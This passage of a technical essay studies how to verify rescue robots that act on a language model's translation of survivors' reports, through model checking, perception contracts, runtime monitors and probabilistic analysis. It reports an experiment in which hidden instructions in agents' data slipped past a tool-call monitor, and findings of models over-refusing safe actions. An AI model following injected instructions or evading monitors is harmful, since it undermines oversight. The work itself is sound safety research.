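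| If a person is lying on the grid, the searcher finds them | Neither misses nor false alarms |
| If a person is lying on the grid, the lifter digs where they are | Neither misses nor false alarms |

The properties that require no further assumptions hold even if the translator is wrong, manipulated or silent, as long as the model check covered its outputs.

The last property can fail even when there are no misses, because a false alarm can send the lifter to the wrong square. The lifter's program was written for at most one person. When the lifter drives to a square, it records the new position without deleting the old one, and it keeps driving as long as there is a reported square where it does not believe it has arrived. Given a true human(2,1) and a false human(1,1), it drives to one square, then to the other, and lifts rubble at the second, which may be the false one.

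Dennis and colleagues use the same method to combine results about the two robots. Model checking shows that if the searcher believes it has found someone, it eventually sends a message. It also shows that a simple version of the lifter, once it has received the message, eventually believes that the person is free. Assuming that every message arrives, they conclude that if the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter will eventually believe that person is free. For the full version of the lifter, they must also assume that its sensors will eventually report the spot clear.

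Even then, the conclusion concerns only what the lifter believes. To prove that the person really is free, one would also have to assume that the lifter's own sensors never report "clear" too early. If they did, the lifter would start pulling out a person who was still under the rubble.

### Why checking every input does not make the inputs true

AJPF checks the robots against every combination of inputs, so its results hold even when the inputs are false, but only for properties that require nothing of the translator. It can't establish the other properties, because the simulated environment produces random reports but contains no person. Without a fact about where the person is, the robots' beliefs about it are neither true nor false in any branch of the search. A real rescue follows only one of these branches, and the proof does not affect which one.

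Verification can reveal false inputs if the model includes the facts they are about. Păsăreanu and colleagues modelled an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it. Their model tracks the aircraft's actual position alongside the network's estimate, and lets the estimate take any value. The model checker found no errors when every estimate was right, but with arbitrary estimates the aircraft can leave the taxiway.

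### How wrong can the inputs be?

These failures can show exactly what the perception component has to get right. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had already proposed looking for the weakest assumptions about the environment that are enough to guarantee a specification. Păsăreanu and colleagues compute such an assumption automatically. It admits every perception component that would keep the aircraft safe and rules out all others. Their algorithm works as follows:

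1. Combine the model of the controller and the aircraft with an error state, which the system enters whenever it violates the safety property.
2. Hide every event except those that the perception component shares with the rest of the system, namely actual positions and estimates.
3. Work backwards from the error state. If the system can get from some state to an error before perception produces another estimate, count that state as an error too.
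4. Merge the states that the same sequence of visible events can lead to. If any of them is an error, the merged state is an error.
5. Permit all sequences that the aircraft can never produce, since they do no harm, and remove the error state. The remaining model is the assumption.

The assumption permits some wrong estimates. Suppose the aircraft is well to the right of the centre line and pointing further right. In the simplest version, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable. One of them wrongly places the aircraft in the middle, and another wrongly has it pointing straight ahead. Both are harmless because they still make the controller turn left.

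The same reasoning, applied by hand to the rescue robots, shows which translator outputs are acceptable. Suppose the sister is in (2,1) and the translator can name any of the nine squares or output `none` or `unknown`. If the only requirement is that the lifter never digs in an empty square, then `human(2,1)`, `none` and `unknown` are all acceptable. If the lifter must also dig her out, only `human(2,1)` is acceptable.

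If the translator instead adds reported(X,Y) and the searching robot confirms each report with its own sensor, all eleven outputs are acceptable. The robot will eventually find the sister if it still covers the whole grid. A strong argument for this design is that the assumption about misses and false alarms then applies to a simple sensor, which engineers can test on a bench, instead of the language model. However, a constant stream of reports could keep sending the robot back to the same few squares, so the model check would have to include reports arriving at any time.

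### Contracts for perception

A perception contract states which outputs a component may produce in each actual situation. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a function M that assigns to each state x of the world a set of outputs M(x). It has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment that the contract covers, the component's output is in M(x).
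- **Correctness:** if the controller acts on any output in M(x), the system stays safe.

For the rescue translator, the contract could permit only human(2,1) or `unknown` as output when a survivor has reported someone in (2,1). This rules out both a wrong square and no output. Engineers can prove correctness from a model of the robots, but they can only test on examples whether the translator conforms to the contract. A language model will conform at best with some probability, and *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues for probabilistic contracts between the layers of language-model agents.

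A contract's guarantee can also be broader than what has been proved. In a keynote paper on verifying autonomous systems, Dennis describes a search-and-rescue rover whose goal-setting agent has a contract with no assumptions. The contract guarantees that the agent picks the position with the strongest heat reading unless the rover needs to recharge. This guarantee covers any set of positions, but Dennis notes that the AJPF proof covered only specific positions built into the simulated environment.

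While the system is running, nobody can compare an output with M(x), because the actual state x is unknown. If the robots knew where the person was, they would not need the translator. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the contract. For an output y, they compute the set of all states that could have produced it:

M⁻¹(y) = {x | y ∈ M(x)}

They tested this on simulated cars with cruise control, whose cameras misjudge distances in rain and fog. They learned the reversed contract from data and made the controller act on the riskiest state in the set. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios in which the original system became unsafe, and those trips took only 2.8 per cent longer on average. They attribute the other failures to learned sets that did not always contain the actual state. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra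 (2023) used a similar method to land a quadcopter safely on a pad. The quadcopter failed to land safely when it used the same vision system without the contract.

If tests showed that the rescue translator sometimes confuses (2,1) with (2,2), the robots could treat human(2,1) as "one of these two squares". The searcher would check both, and the lifter would dump rubble on neither. This works well when the translator's mistakes follow a pattern. If the translator could confuse any square with any other, every output could mean any of the nine squares, and the robots couldn't use it to decide where to look.

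### Monitoring the assumptions

Even if nobody can prove an assumption in advance, software may be able to check it while the system is running. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) recommend this in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* because assumptions about an environment cannot be settled until the environment is known.

In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) generate the monitor and the simulated environment for AJPF from the same description, so that the two stay consistent. They tried this on a cruise-control agent and proved that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually either believe this again or be braking. With every combination of inputs, the check explored 949 states in about 19 minutes. Assuming the driver never accelerates when it is unsafe, and never accelerates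 and brakes at once, reduced this to 355 states in less than 5 minutes.

The assumptions save time, but they can exclude unsafe behaviour that may still occur. Ferrando and colleagues changed the program so that it always obeyed the driver. The property was then false in general, because a driver who kept accelerating could prevent the car from ever braking. The program still passed the check under the assumptions, because they excluded such a driver. In a motorway simulation, the car could crash this way. The monitor detected the unsafe acceleration and reported which assumption the driver had violated.

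In a longer version, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, let developers write assumptions in near-ordinary language. For the rescue robots, one could read:

```
when lifter believes human(2,1) it does not believe human(1,1)
```

A monitor with this rule would detect the two conflicting reports that confused the lifter earlier. It could not tell which was false, but it could stop the lifter and alert the rescue team.

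The monitor's inputs are the agent's actions and the beliefs that the abstraction engine adds and removes, so it relies on the same predicates as the agent. If the cruise control's abstraction engine wrongly reports that it is safe to accelerate, both the agent and the monitor treat the report as true. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) notes that monitoring usually assumes perfect information about the system, which faulty sensors do not provide. Sokolsky and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in ordinary software, where an input library may change the format of the data before the monitor receives it. They add a proof that each alarm corresponds to a real violation. If a language model translated the data for the monitor, such a proof would have to cover the translation.

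### What can a monitor observe about meaning?

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that some verified properties cannot be monitored, for example because they depend on hidden physical states or on the future. The position of a buried person is a hidden physical state.

In their work on taxiing aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed a stricter assumption that mentions only the network's estimates, so a monitor can check it without knowing the aircraft's actual position. This is possible because the model includes the aircraft's starting position and the effect of each steering command, so some sequences of estimates are safe wherever the aircraft really is. However, the probability that the assumption is violated approaches 1 the longer the aircraft taxis, although it rises much more slowly with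 a more accurate network. A monitor that stops the aircraft at each violation keeps it safe, but will almost certainly stop it eventually.

An assumption of this kind would be useless for the lifting robot. No known starting position or command reveals where the sister is, so any output that names a square might be false. To guarantee that the lifter never digs in an empty square, the monitor would have to block all nine predicates and allow only `none` and `unknown`, so the lifter would never set off.

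Even with access to the transcript, the monitor can still miss a mistranslation. Suppose it checks that the translator names only squares the survivor mentioned. The woman who reported her sister in "two, one" also said that she had come out through "one, one" and found nobody there, so the false output human(1,1) would pass. Catching the mistake requires understanding what she said about each square.

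Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, found this limit with language-model agents that use software tools. Their monitor applies fixed tests to the agent's tool calls, such as whether someone approved a refund before the agent issued it, and reports separately whether the agent or its environment broke the contract. On 571 recorded interactions, it caught 87 per cent of the unsafe ones, and 97 per cent of those it flagged were unsafe. They describe the unsafe interactions it missed as semantic and beyond what such tests can decide.

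In another experiment, attackers hid instructions in the data that agents read. The monitor reduced the attackers' success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent. In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no harmful tool call that the monitor could have blocked. But in 18 per cent of them, the attack led the agent to make a call containing only legitimate values, so the monitor had nothing to flag. A monitor would also have nothing to flag if a manipulated translator output human(1,1).

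To check meaning, the system needs another source of information. The robot could repeat its interpretation to the survivor and ask, "Your sister is in two, one?" This tests the translation, but not whether the survivor is right. A second language model could translate the same report, but models often make the same mistakes. The searching robot could confirm each report, which would test whether the belief is true. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a component report "unknown" when it cannot rely on its interpretation, and that a simple, verified controller take over when the assumptions behind a safety argument fail.

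These checks catch false alarms much better than misses. If the translator wrongly outputs `human(1,1)`, the survivor can correct it and the searching robot can check that square. If the translator misses the sister, it outputs `none`, as it would for a remark about the cold, so nothing prompts anyone to check. To find such misses, the rescue team would have to reread the reports that produced no predicate, or have the robot search every square regardless of the translator's output.

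## What happens when a morally relevant fact is never translated?

Rereading the reports that produced no predicate would not catch every miss, because a translator can name the right square and still leave out the fact that should stop the robot from digging there. Suppose the woman says, "My sister's in two, one. There's a cracked gas pipe right beside her, I can hear it hissing." The translator outputs human(2,1), which is true. The lifting robot drives to (2,1) and starts lifting, and a spark from metal scraping on concrete could ignite the gas. (This report and the plans about gas below are fictional. The published rescue example has no gas in it.)

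The warning can go missing in two ways. In a vocabulary omission, the vocabulary has no predicate for gas, so no translator could pass the warning on. In a translator omission, the vocabulary contains gas(X,Y), but the translator does not assert it.

### How silence becomes permission

The original plans have no term for gas. The guard for lifting rubble checks only the person's position, the robot's position and whether the rubble is clear, so nothing the woman says about gas can affect the guard's result.

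Now suppose the developers add the predicate gas(X,Y) and change the lifting robot's plans:

```
+!free(human) : { B human(X,Y), B at(X,Y), ~B clear, ~B gas(X,Y) }
                <- lift(rubble);

+!free(human) : { B human(X,Y), B at(X,Y), ~B clear, B gas(X,Y) }
                <- alert(team);
```

If the translator outputs both human(2,1) and gas(2,1), the robot alerts the rescue team and does not lift. If it outputs only human(2,1), the guard ~B gas(2,1) holds under the closed-world assumption, so the robot lifts even though it received no information that the square was free of gas. It behaves as it did before the developers added the gas predicate.

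Two details of the translator can cause the same failure. The grammar shown earlier allows one predicate per report, so the translator would have to leave out either the sister or the gas. If the two predicates arrive separately, the robot may start lifting before it receives the warning.

### What the model checker covers

The inputs for a model check come from the agent's own program. Once the plans mention gas, those inputs include gas(2,1), and the checker tries all four combinations of gas(2,1) and human(2,1) being present or absent. A translator omission just produces one of these combinations. The developers can prove that the robot never chooses to lift in a square where it believes there is gas, whatever the translator leaves out.

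The input "human(2,1) and nothing else" can mean either that there is no gas or that there is gas and the translator missed it. In both cases, the robot lifts and the proof holds.

As with the taxiing aircraft, the developers can expose the difference by adding the gas itself to the model. The property "the robot never lifts where there is gas" then fails on a run with a missed report.

Nothing similar works for a vocabulary omission. If no plan mentions gas, then gas is not on the list of inputs, no run contains it, and no formula about the agent's beliefs can refer to it. The developers could add gas to the environment, but only if they thought of it, and then they would probably add the predicate as well. A successful check is therefore no evidence that the vocabulary is complete.

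Proof checkers for mathematics have the same limit. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into the language of the proof checker Lean and then prove the conclusions. Lean checks that a proof follows from the translated premises, but not that the translation is faithful. The possible errors they list include omitting a premise and dropping a condition, which would turn "You can dig there once they've shut off the gas" into "You can dig there". When they separated translation from proof, DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated some premises in ways that none of their checks detected.

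### What noticing requires

Philosophers have long distinguished seeing a fact from noticing that it matters. Lawrence Blum, in *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1991), describes two seated train passengers and a woman standing with full shopping bags. Both see her, but only one registers that she is uncomfortable. Barbara Herman argues in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1985) that before people can apply any principle to a situation, they need "rules of moral salience" to pick out the features that call for moral attention.

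In a translator omission, the language model, like the inattentive passenger, misses the gas even though the word "gas" is in the transcript and the predicate is available. In a vocabulary omission, the model may identify the gas but have no predicate for reporting it to the robot. Improving the model's ability to identify morally relevant facts therefore helps only if the robot has predicates for them.

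It is harder to say whether a language model notices anything in the sense these philosophers mean. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the "facsimile problem", the difficulty of telling whether a model reasons about a moral problem or reproduces patterns from its training data. For a translator, the difference matters mainly with unusual hazards. Reproducing patterns is probably enough for a gas leak, because so many texts treat one as dangerous, but it may fail for a danger that few people have written about.

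### Do language models notice without being asked?

Most tests of moral reasoning leave the model much less to do in identifying the morally relevant facts. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out that the short cases typically used contain only relevant details, describe actions with loaded verbs such as "steal", and end by asking what to do. They compared six models with members of the public on 12 published cases of this kind. Several hundred assessors each saw pairs of answers and chose the one that better identified the morally relevant features. Four of the six models did significantly better than the people.

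The researchers then wrote 12 new cases with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail. No model did significantly better than the public, and three did significantly worse. The score of the weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, implies that assessors would prefer the human answer about 59 per cent of the time. That gap is modest, the researchers had picked the best of several human answers for each case, and the models are now old.

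*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, is more optimistic. The researchers asked eight recent models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then repeated the request after adding emotional stories, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. The lists kept nearly the same meaning, with an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists about unrelated cases.

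This is good evidence that noise does not completely disrupt the models, but a single omission would barely lower the score, which averages over all the features on a list. If a model lists ten features and then drops one whose closest remaining match scores 0.6, the average falls by only 0.04. The added noise often changed how many features the models listed, and the researchers accept that their measure may be too coarse to detect some moral shifts.

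Both experiments asked for morally relevant features, but a rescue translator might be asked only where people are. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) show how much the request matters. Professional philosophers had listed what a good analysis of each of 100 dilemmas should consider. Three frontier models captured 84 to 89 per cent of this content when asked to write such a list, but only 68 to 72 per cent when they analysed the dilemma freely. Zhu and Lazar argue that a good analysis need not mention everything, which is fair for an essay, but a robot about to dig needs the warning.

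Tests with simulated household robots show a larger gap. In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) placed hazards in kitchens, such as a phone in a sink. Given a text description of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 92.5 per cent of the hazards when asked about them, but dealt with only 60.1 per cent when it had to act during a task. It may have noticed some of the remaining hazards without acting on them, which would be just as dangerous as missing them.

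*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) removed perception from the problem by giving models a complete written description of each scene. Asked whether single actions were safe, Gemini 3 Pro identified 99.2 per cent of the unsafe ones. When it planned whole tasks without any safety instructions, only 37 per cent of its plans avoided every hazard. Some drop was inevitable because each scene contained about 12 potential hazards, but if the model had avoided each one independently and as reliably as it recognised unsafe actions, about 91 per cent of its plans would have been free of hazards.

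Adding safety guidelines, examples of safe plans and an instruction to review the plan raised the figure to 85 per cent. So the model already had much of the necessary knowledge, and the prompt brought it out. However, the guidelines summarised the hazards in the benchmark. The improvement is therefore evidence about hazards that someone has already listed, but little evidence about facts that the vocabulary omits.

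Summarizing medical records is closer to the translator's job, because the model has to condense a long text into the parts that matter. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch et al., 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-generated summaries of patients' records, in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five invented statements. If a rescue translator made errors in similar proportions, a test that counted only false predicates would miss most of them.

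### Asking about every hazard

The simplest remedy for translator omissions is to require an answer of yes, no or unknown about each hazard in the vocabulary. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, give a reason to expect this to work better than asking for a list. They showed models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". F1 scores rose from 0.60 for the smallest model to 0.77 for the largest when the models judged one word at a time, but from 0.26 to 0.48 when they had to list all the words that fit. Letting a stronger model reason first almost closed the gap, but only where there was an exact rule, unlike "dangerous to dig near".

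The answers help only if the guards change too. If `no` adds the belief no_gas(X,Y), the robot can require that belief before it lifts:

```
+!free(human) : { B human(X,Y), B at(X,Y), ~B clear,
                  B no_gas(X,Y), ~B gas(X,Y) }
                <- lift(rubble);
```

A missing answer now prevents lifting, which creates several problems. Most survivors will not mention gas, so the correct answer will usually be `unknown`, and the robot will need another way to find out, such as using a gas sensor or asking the survivor. Some models also invent an answer when they should choose `unknown`, as Usman's experiments with required fields showed. Others are too cautious. Gemini 3 Pro wrongly rejected 22.7 per cent of the safe actions in CAPSafe.

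Caution can also make agents worse at their task. In *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), agents that worked from images had to identify risks before planning. This improved their safety by 9.3 per cent on average but reduced their task success by 9.4 per cent.

Waiting can also do harm when a person is running out of air. Requiring no_gas before lifting is sensible if gas leaks are common after earthquakes and an explosion would kill several people. For a rare and minor hazard, the original guard may be better. Someone has to make this choice for each hazard, because a model checker can't.

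Allowing three possible answers per square instead of two also increases the number of combinations of gas reports in the model check, from 2⁹ = 512 to 3⁹ = 19,683 for nine squares. The questions still cover only the hazards the developers thought of.

### Separating "no evidence" from "false"

Some logics build the distinction between ignorance and falsehood into the meaning of every statement. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, an extended version of a 2025 paper, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) ask a language model separately whether it can verify each statement and whether it can refute it. The answers form a pair ⟨u,v⟩. If the model can do neither, it lacks evidence. If it claims to do both, its information is contradictory, and their logic keeps the contradiction from making every other statement provable.

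For gas(2,1), with the survivors' reports as the evidence, the two kinds of guard would work like this:

| What survivors say | Verified? | Refuted? | Old guard: ~B gas | New guard: B no_gas and ~B gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can hear gas hissing beside her" | Yes | No | Wait | Wait |
| "They've shut off the gas there" | No | Yes | Lift | Lift |
| Nothing about gas | No | No | Lift | Wait |
| One of each | Yes | Yes | Wait | Wait |

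The outcome changes only when the agent receives no report about gas. A BDI programmer can get this behaviour with two ordinary predicates, `gas` and `no_gas`, without replacing the agent's logic. The new logic would be more useful if the agent had to draw long chains of conclusions from contradictory reports.

Allen and colleagues tested the pairs on factual questions. The pairs improved the F1 score, averaged over the classes, by about six percentage points compared with asking for a single verdict, but the system answered fewer questions because it abstained when the evidence was missing or contradictory. They also applied the method to a medical knowledge base with 940 statements and found 92 contradictions that reflected medically significant errors, including the conclusion that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma.

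The reasoner queries the model only about statements its formal language can express. If the language has no word for gas, the reasoner never queries the model about gas, and the logic cannot even represent that the answer is unknown.

### A second extractor

A second language model could read the same transcript and produce its own predicates, and the robot would act if either model reported a hazard. But models often make the same mistakes, and these seem to include omissions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), four models answered questions about research papers. Each left out between 64 and 68 pieces of information that experts had included, and the models tended to omit the same ones. Two were from Google and two from OpenAI, so choosing a second model from a different company may not help much.

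The second model should work from the transcript without seeing the first model's output. When Chen and colleagues had models review lists with planted errors, the models detected wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can see an added item in the list and question it, but has to redo the original task to find a missing one.

A gas sensor or a simple search for words such as "gas", "smoke" and "water" would probably fail in different ways from a language model. The word search takes almost no compute, but it would miss "it smells like rotten eggs" and raise an alarm at "there's no gas". But if both extractors use the same vocabulary, neither can report a hazard outside it.

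### A predicate for everything else

A vocabulary omission needs a different remedy, a predicate that means "the report contains something important that no other predicate covers". If the translator outputs other_concern(2,1), the robot waits and sends the woman's original words to the rescue team, who need them because the predicate doesn't mention gas. The developers can include this predicate in the model check like any other and prove that the robot does not choose to lift while it believes there is an unresolved concern.

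The guard must again require a positive answer, here that the translator checked for other concerns and found none. Otherwise, the robot would be allowed to dig even if the translator had never checked.

One way for software to look for important omissions is to translate the predicates back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original report, as *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) does with logical formulas. "There is a person in square two, one" leaves out the gas pipe, and it also leaves out the woman's remark that the person is her sister. The comparison therefore shows that something is missing, but not whether it matters.

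Lin and colleagues built an omission detector that learns what matters from past human decisions. They trained it on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include in a summary. A language model then checks whether the 100 highest-ranked sentences appear in the AI-generated summary. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten suspected omissions for each of 25 patients, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 per patient. When a language model ranked the sentences instead, the average was 3.3. The check took under 20 seconds and cost at most 13 cents per summary on average.

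Because this method works with sentences, not predicates, it could flag the gas pipe even if the vocabulary had no word for it. But to train it, a rescue team would need thousands of survivors' reports with notes on what experienced rescuers took from them. The detector also learns the omissions in its training data, so it ranks low anything that clinicians routinely left out.

Every flag takes up a person's attention. In the hospital test, roughly four in ten of the suspected omissions were confirmed by neither clinician. Survivors' reports contain many details that might matter, and a team that receives dozens of trivial warnings may stop reading them carefully. If the network is down, nobody can answer a flag, so the developers must decide in advance whether the robot digs or waits.

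The predicate also depends on the model identifying the concern, although developers can at least ask for it directly in the translator's prompt. When Zhu and Lazar asked for complete lists, even the best model missed 11 per cent of what the philosophers had included. But developers can use the flagged reports to see what their vocabulary lacks, then add a predicate for gas, write plans for it and run the model check again.

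### People leave things out too

A fair comparison must also count the facts that people miss. Human developers chose a vocabulary with no term for gas, and they left the runway lights out of one of the aircraft's ethical labels. An operator listening to a distressed woman over a bad radio link might also write down "two, one" and forget the pipe.

The experiments support this reply. In the research-paper test, the models found between 51 and 62 facts that were in the papers but missing from the experts' answers. Zhu and Lazar compared the philosophers' lists with those of 11 models on 100 dilemmas. They counted 5,748 considerations that only a model had listed and 2,542 that only the philosophers had, even though they had chosen cases where the philosophers seemed to have the most to add. A longer list is not always better, but the philosophers clearly missed things. In the 2025 experiment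 by Kilov and colleagues, professional philosophers did no better than the public at spotting relevant features.

So it would be wrong to reject a language model merely because it sometimes omits a morally relevant fact. But an operator who notices the hissing can stop the robot even if nobody had thought of gas before, which a translator limited to human(X,Y) cannot do. Robots that share one model may also repeat the same omission at every site, while different operators will forget different things.

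The language models' long lists are most useful before deployment. Developers could ask several language models which hazards a rescue robot might hear about, compare the answers with those of experienced rescuers, and choose predicates from the combined list. To keep model checking manageable, they would have to leave some hazards out and rely on other_concern for those.

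## How often will the whole agent go wrong, given measured error rates?

Even if the developers choose the predicates and guards well, the translator will sometimes miss a hazard, and the robot may then lift rubble beside it. A probabilistic model checker can estimate how often this will happen by combining the program with the measured error rates of its components.

### From an error table to a Markov chain

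Suppose the rescue team tests its translator on 1,050 recorded reports. To keep the example simple, survivors mention every hazard there is.

| | Translator reports a hazard | Translator reports none |
|---|---|---|
| 150 reports with a hazard | 147 | 3 |
| 900 reports without one | 45 | 855 |

Engineers call this a confusion matrix. Dividing each number by its row's total gives a miss rate of 2 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

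These rates can serve as transition probabilities in a Markov chain. A Markov chain has a finite set of states, a starting state, and a probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step. The probabilities depend only on the current state and not on how the system got there. Suppose the robot makes 50 decisions about whether to lift rubble, and there is a hazard in 10 per cent of them. In the language of PRISM, a widely available probabilistic model checker, the core of the chain looks like this:

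```
[] step=0 & n<50    -> 0.10:(hazard'=true)&(step'=1) + 0.90:(hazard'=false)&(step'=1);
[] step=1 & hazard  -> 0.98:(warned'=true)&(step'=2) + 0.02:(warned'=false)&(step'=2);
[] step=1 & !hazard -> 0.05:(warned'=true)&(step'=2) + 0.95:(warned'=false)&(step'=2);
[] step=2 & warned  -> (n'=n+1)&(step'=0);
[] step=2 & !warned -> (bad'=bad|hazard)&(n'=n+1)&(step'=0);
```

Each line gives a condition, then the possible changes with their probabilities. A prime marks a variable's next value. The first line sets whether there is a hazard, the next two contain the confusion matrix, and the last two describe the robot, which waits if it has a warning and lifts otherwise. The variable `bad` becomes true if the robot lifts beside a hazard.

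The query `P=? [ F bad ]` then asks for the probability that the robot ever does so. To answer it, PRISM uses the fact that the probability of reaching `bad` from any state is the weighted average of the probabilities from its successors. Here the calculation is short enough to do by hand. A decision goes wrong if there is a hazard and the translator misses it, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. If x(r) is the chance of at least one such mistake in the next r decisions, then

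x(r) = 0.002 + 0.998 · x(r − 1), with x(0) = 0

and so x(r) = 1 − (1 − 0.002)^r. For 50 decisions this is about 9.5 per cent. A translator that catches 98 per cent of hazards would still let the robot lift beside one in almost every tenth mission.

The chain contains no error rate for the BDI program because a model checker can prove that the robot always waits when it believes there is a hazard. If a language model also decided whether to lift, the team would have to measure a second error rate and add it to the chain.

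A Markov chain needs a probability for everything that can vary. When one is unknown, the team can use a Markov decision process, which also allows states with a free choice between actions, each with its own probabilities. The checker then computes the highest and lowest probability over all ways of choosing. Suppose the team doesn't know how common hazards are and makes their presence a free choice. The lowest probability of `bad` is zero, because there may be no hazards. The highest is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64 per cent, with a hazard at every decision. So the 9.5 per cent depends heavily on how common hazards are, which has nothing to do with the translator.

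### Getting the chain from a real program

A chain written by hand may not match the agent's program. In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster avoid this by generating the chain with AJPF. AJPF does not normally record the probability of each random branch, so they added a Java class that labels the branches with their probabilities. AJPF then exports the whole structure to PRISM.

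They tried this on an unmanned aircraft whose program evades whenever it believes a collision is coming. Its radar detects a possible collision 90 per cent of the time, and PRISM calculated a 90 per cent probability that the aircraft would evade. In a more complex version, the aircraft also had to take off, talk to air traffic control and follow a navigation system that sometimes sent commands to land or change heading. The probability of evading fell to 30 per cent, although the radar was as reliable as before.

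The query tests only whether the aircraft performed the action called "evade". Landing might also have avoided the collision, so the aircraft did not necessarily crash in the other 70 per cent of cases.

The export saves time for a team that keeps measuring its translator. The error rates are only labels on the model's branches, so a new miss rate would require repeating the check but not rebuilding the model. In a test with satellites and a different model checker, Spin, AJPF took five to nine minutes to build each model, while Spin took 2 to 22 seconds to check a property.

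How much a component's errors matter also depends on the plans around it. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative modelling and analysis of BDI agents*, added probabilities to CAN, the BDI language that CAN-verify checks. Their robot has to wrap two products before they spoil, and its standard wrapping breaks 10 per cent of the time. They changed only how the robot divides its time between the two jobs:

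| How the robot chooses its next job | Both products succeed |
|---|---|
| Always the most urgent, in order of arrival, or one step of each in turn | 0% |
| At random, favouring urgent jobs | 6% |
| The same, but ignoring products already packed or spoiled | 51% |
| The same, but also allowing for the steps each job still needs | 97% |

The wrapping was equally unreliable in every row. When Archibald and colleagues raised its failure rate from 10 to 90 per cent, the best strategy's success rate dropped by no more than 20 per cent, because switching between the jobs let the robot use the standard wrapping less often. A designer who worked only on better wrapping would have missed most of the available improvement.

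*Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, a companion paper by the same researchers, models CAN programs as Markov decision processes, which lets a tool search for the strategy with the highest chance of success. CAN-verify itself still uses PRISM only to check yes-or-no properties, though Xu and colleagues expect adding probabilities to take little work.

### Replacing a neural network with its error table

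None of these agents has a learned component that interprets its surroundings. The taxiing aircraft does, and Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced its camera and neural network with confusion matrices from 11,108 images. This is the table for the aircraft's heading:

| Actual heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
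|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A second table covers the distance from the centre line. The size of the resulting model depends on the number of rows and columns, not on the size of the network, so the same method would work for a language model with a trillion parameters if it chose from a short list of predicates.

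The published program also shows why the network's accuracy alone doesn't give the system's failure rate. When the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight ahead, the network estimates both distance and heading correctly 57 per cent of the time (0.842 × 0.675). Yet the controller correctly keeps the aircraft going straight about 61 per cent of the time, because some pairs of errors cancel out. If the network wrongly places the aircraft to the right of the line and pointing left, the controller treats it as already returning to the line and keeps it going straight. Multiplying the two accuracies assumes that errors in distance and heading are independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity and point out that a single table covering both estimates would be more precise.

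They also tested a check that uses activity inside the network to reject images the network is likely to get wrong. The check rejected 18 per cent of the images, and accuracy on heading rose from 70 to 76 per cent. After a rejection the system takes another picture, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. In the model, each new picture has the same 82 per cent chance of passing, so ten rejections in a row have a probability of about three in 100 million. That figure is realistic only if each picture's chance of passing is independent of the others. Dirt on the lens that spoiled the first picture would probably spoil the next nine. Likewise, a translator that can't follow a survivor's dialect won't necessarily do better when the survivor repeats herself.

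Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, go a step further and use the error table to design the controller. Their mobile robot stops at waypoints, where a neural network predicts whether it is about to collide with another moving object. It must finish its journey without a collision with a probability of at least 0.9, and should also be quick. They split the network's predictions by whether its confidence was at least 80 per cent:

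| | Misses a collision | Gives a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 7% | 5% |
| Not confident | 11% | 50% |

The controller can then respond differently to a confident and a hesitant warning. It has four settings, each the probability of waiting after one kind of prediction. Varying each setting from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 gives 14,641 controllers. PRISM analyses each one, and the designers keep those that meet the requirement and offer the best trade-offs between safety and speed.

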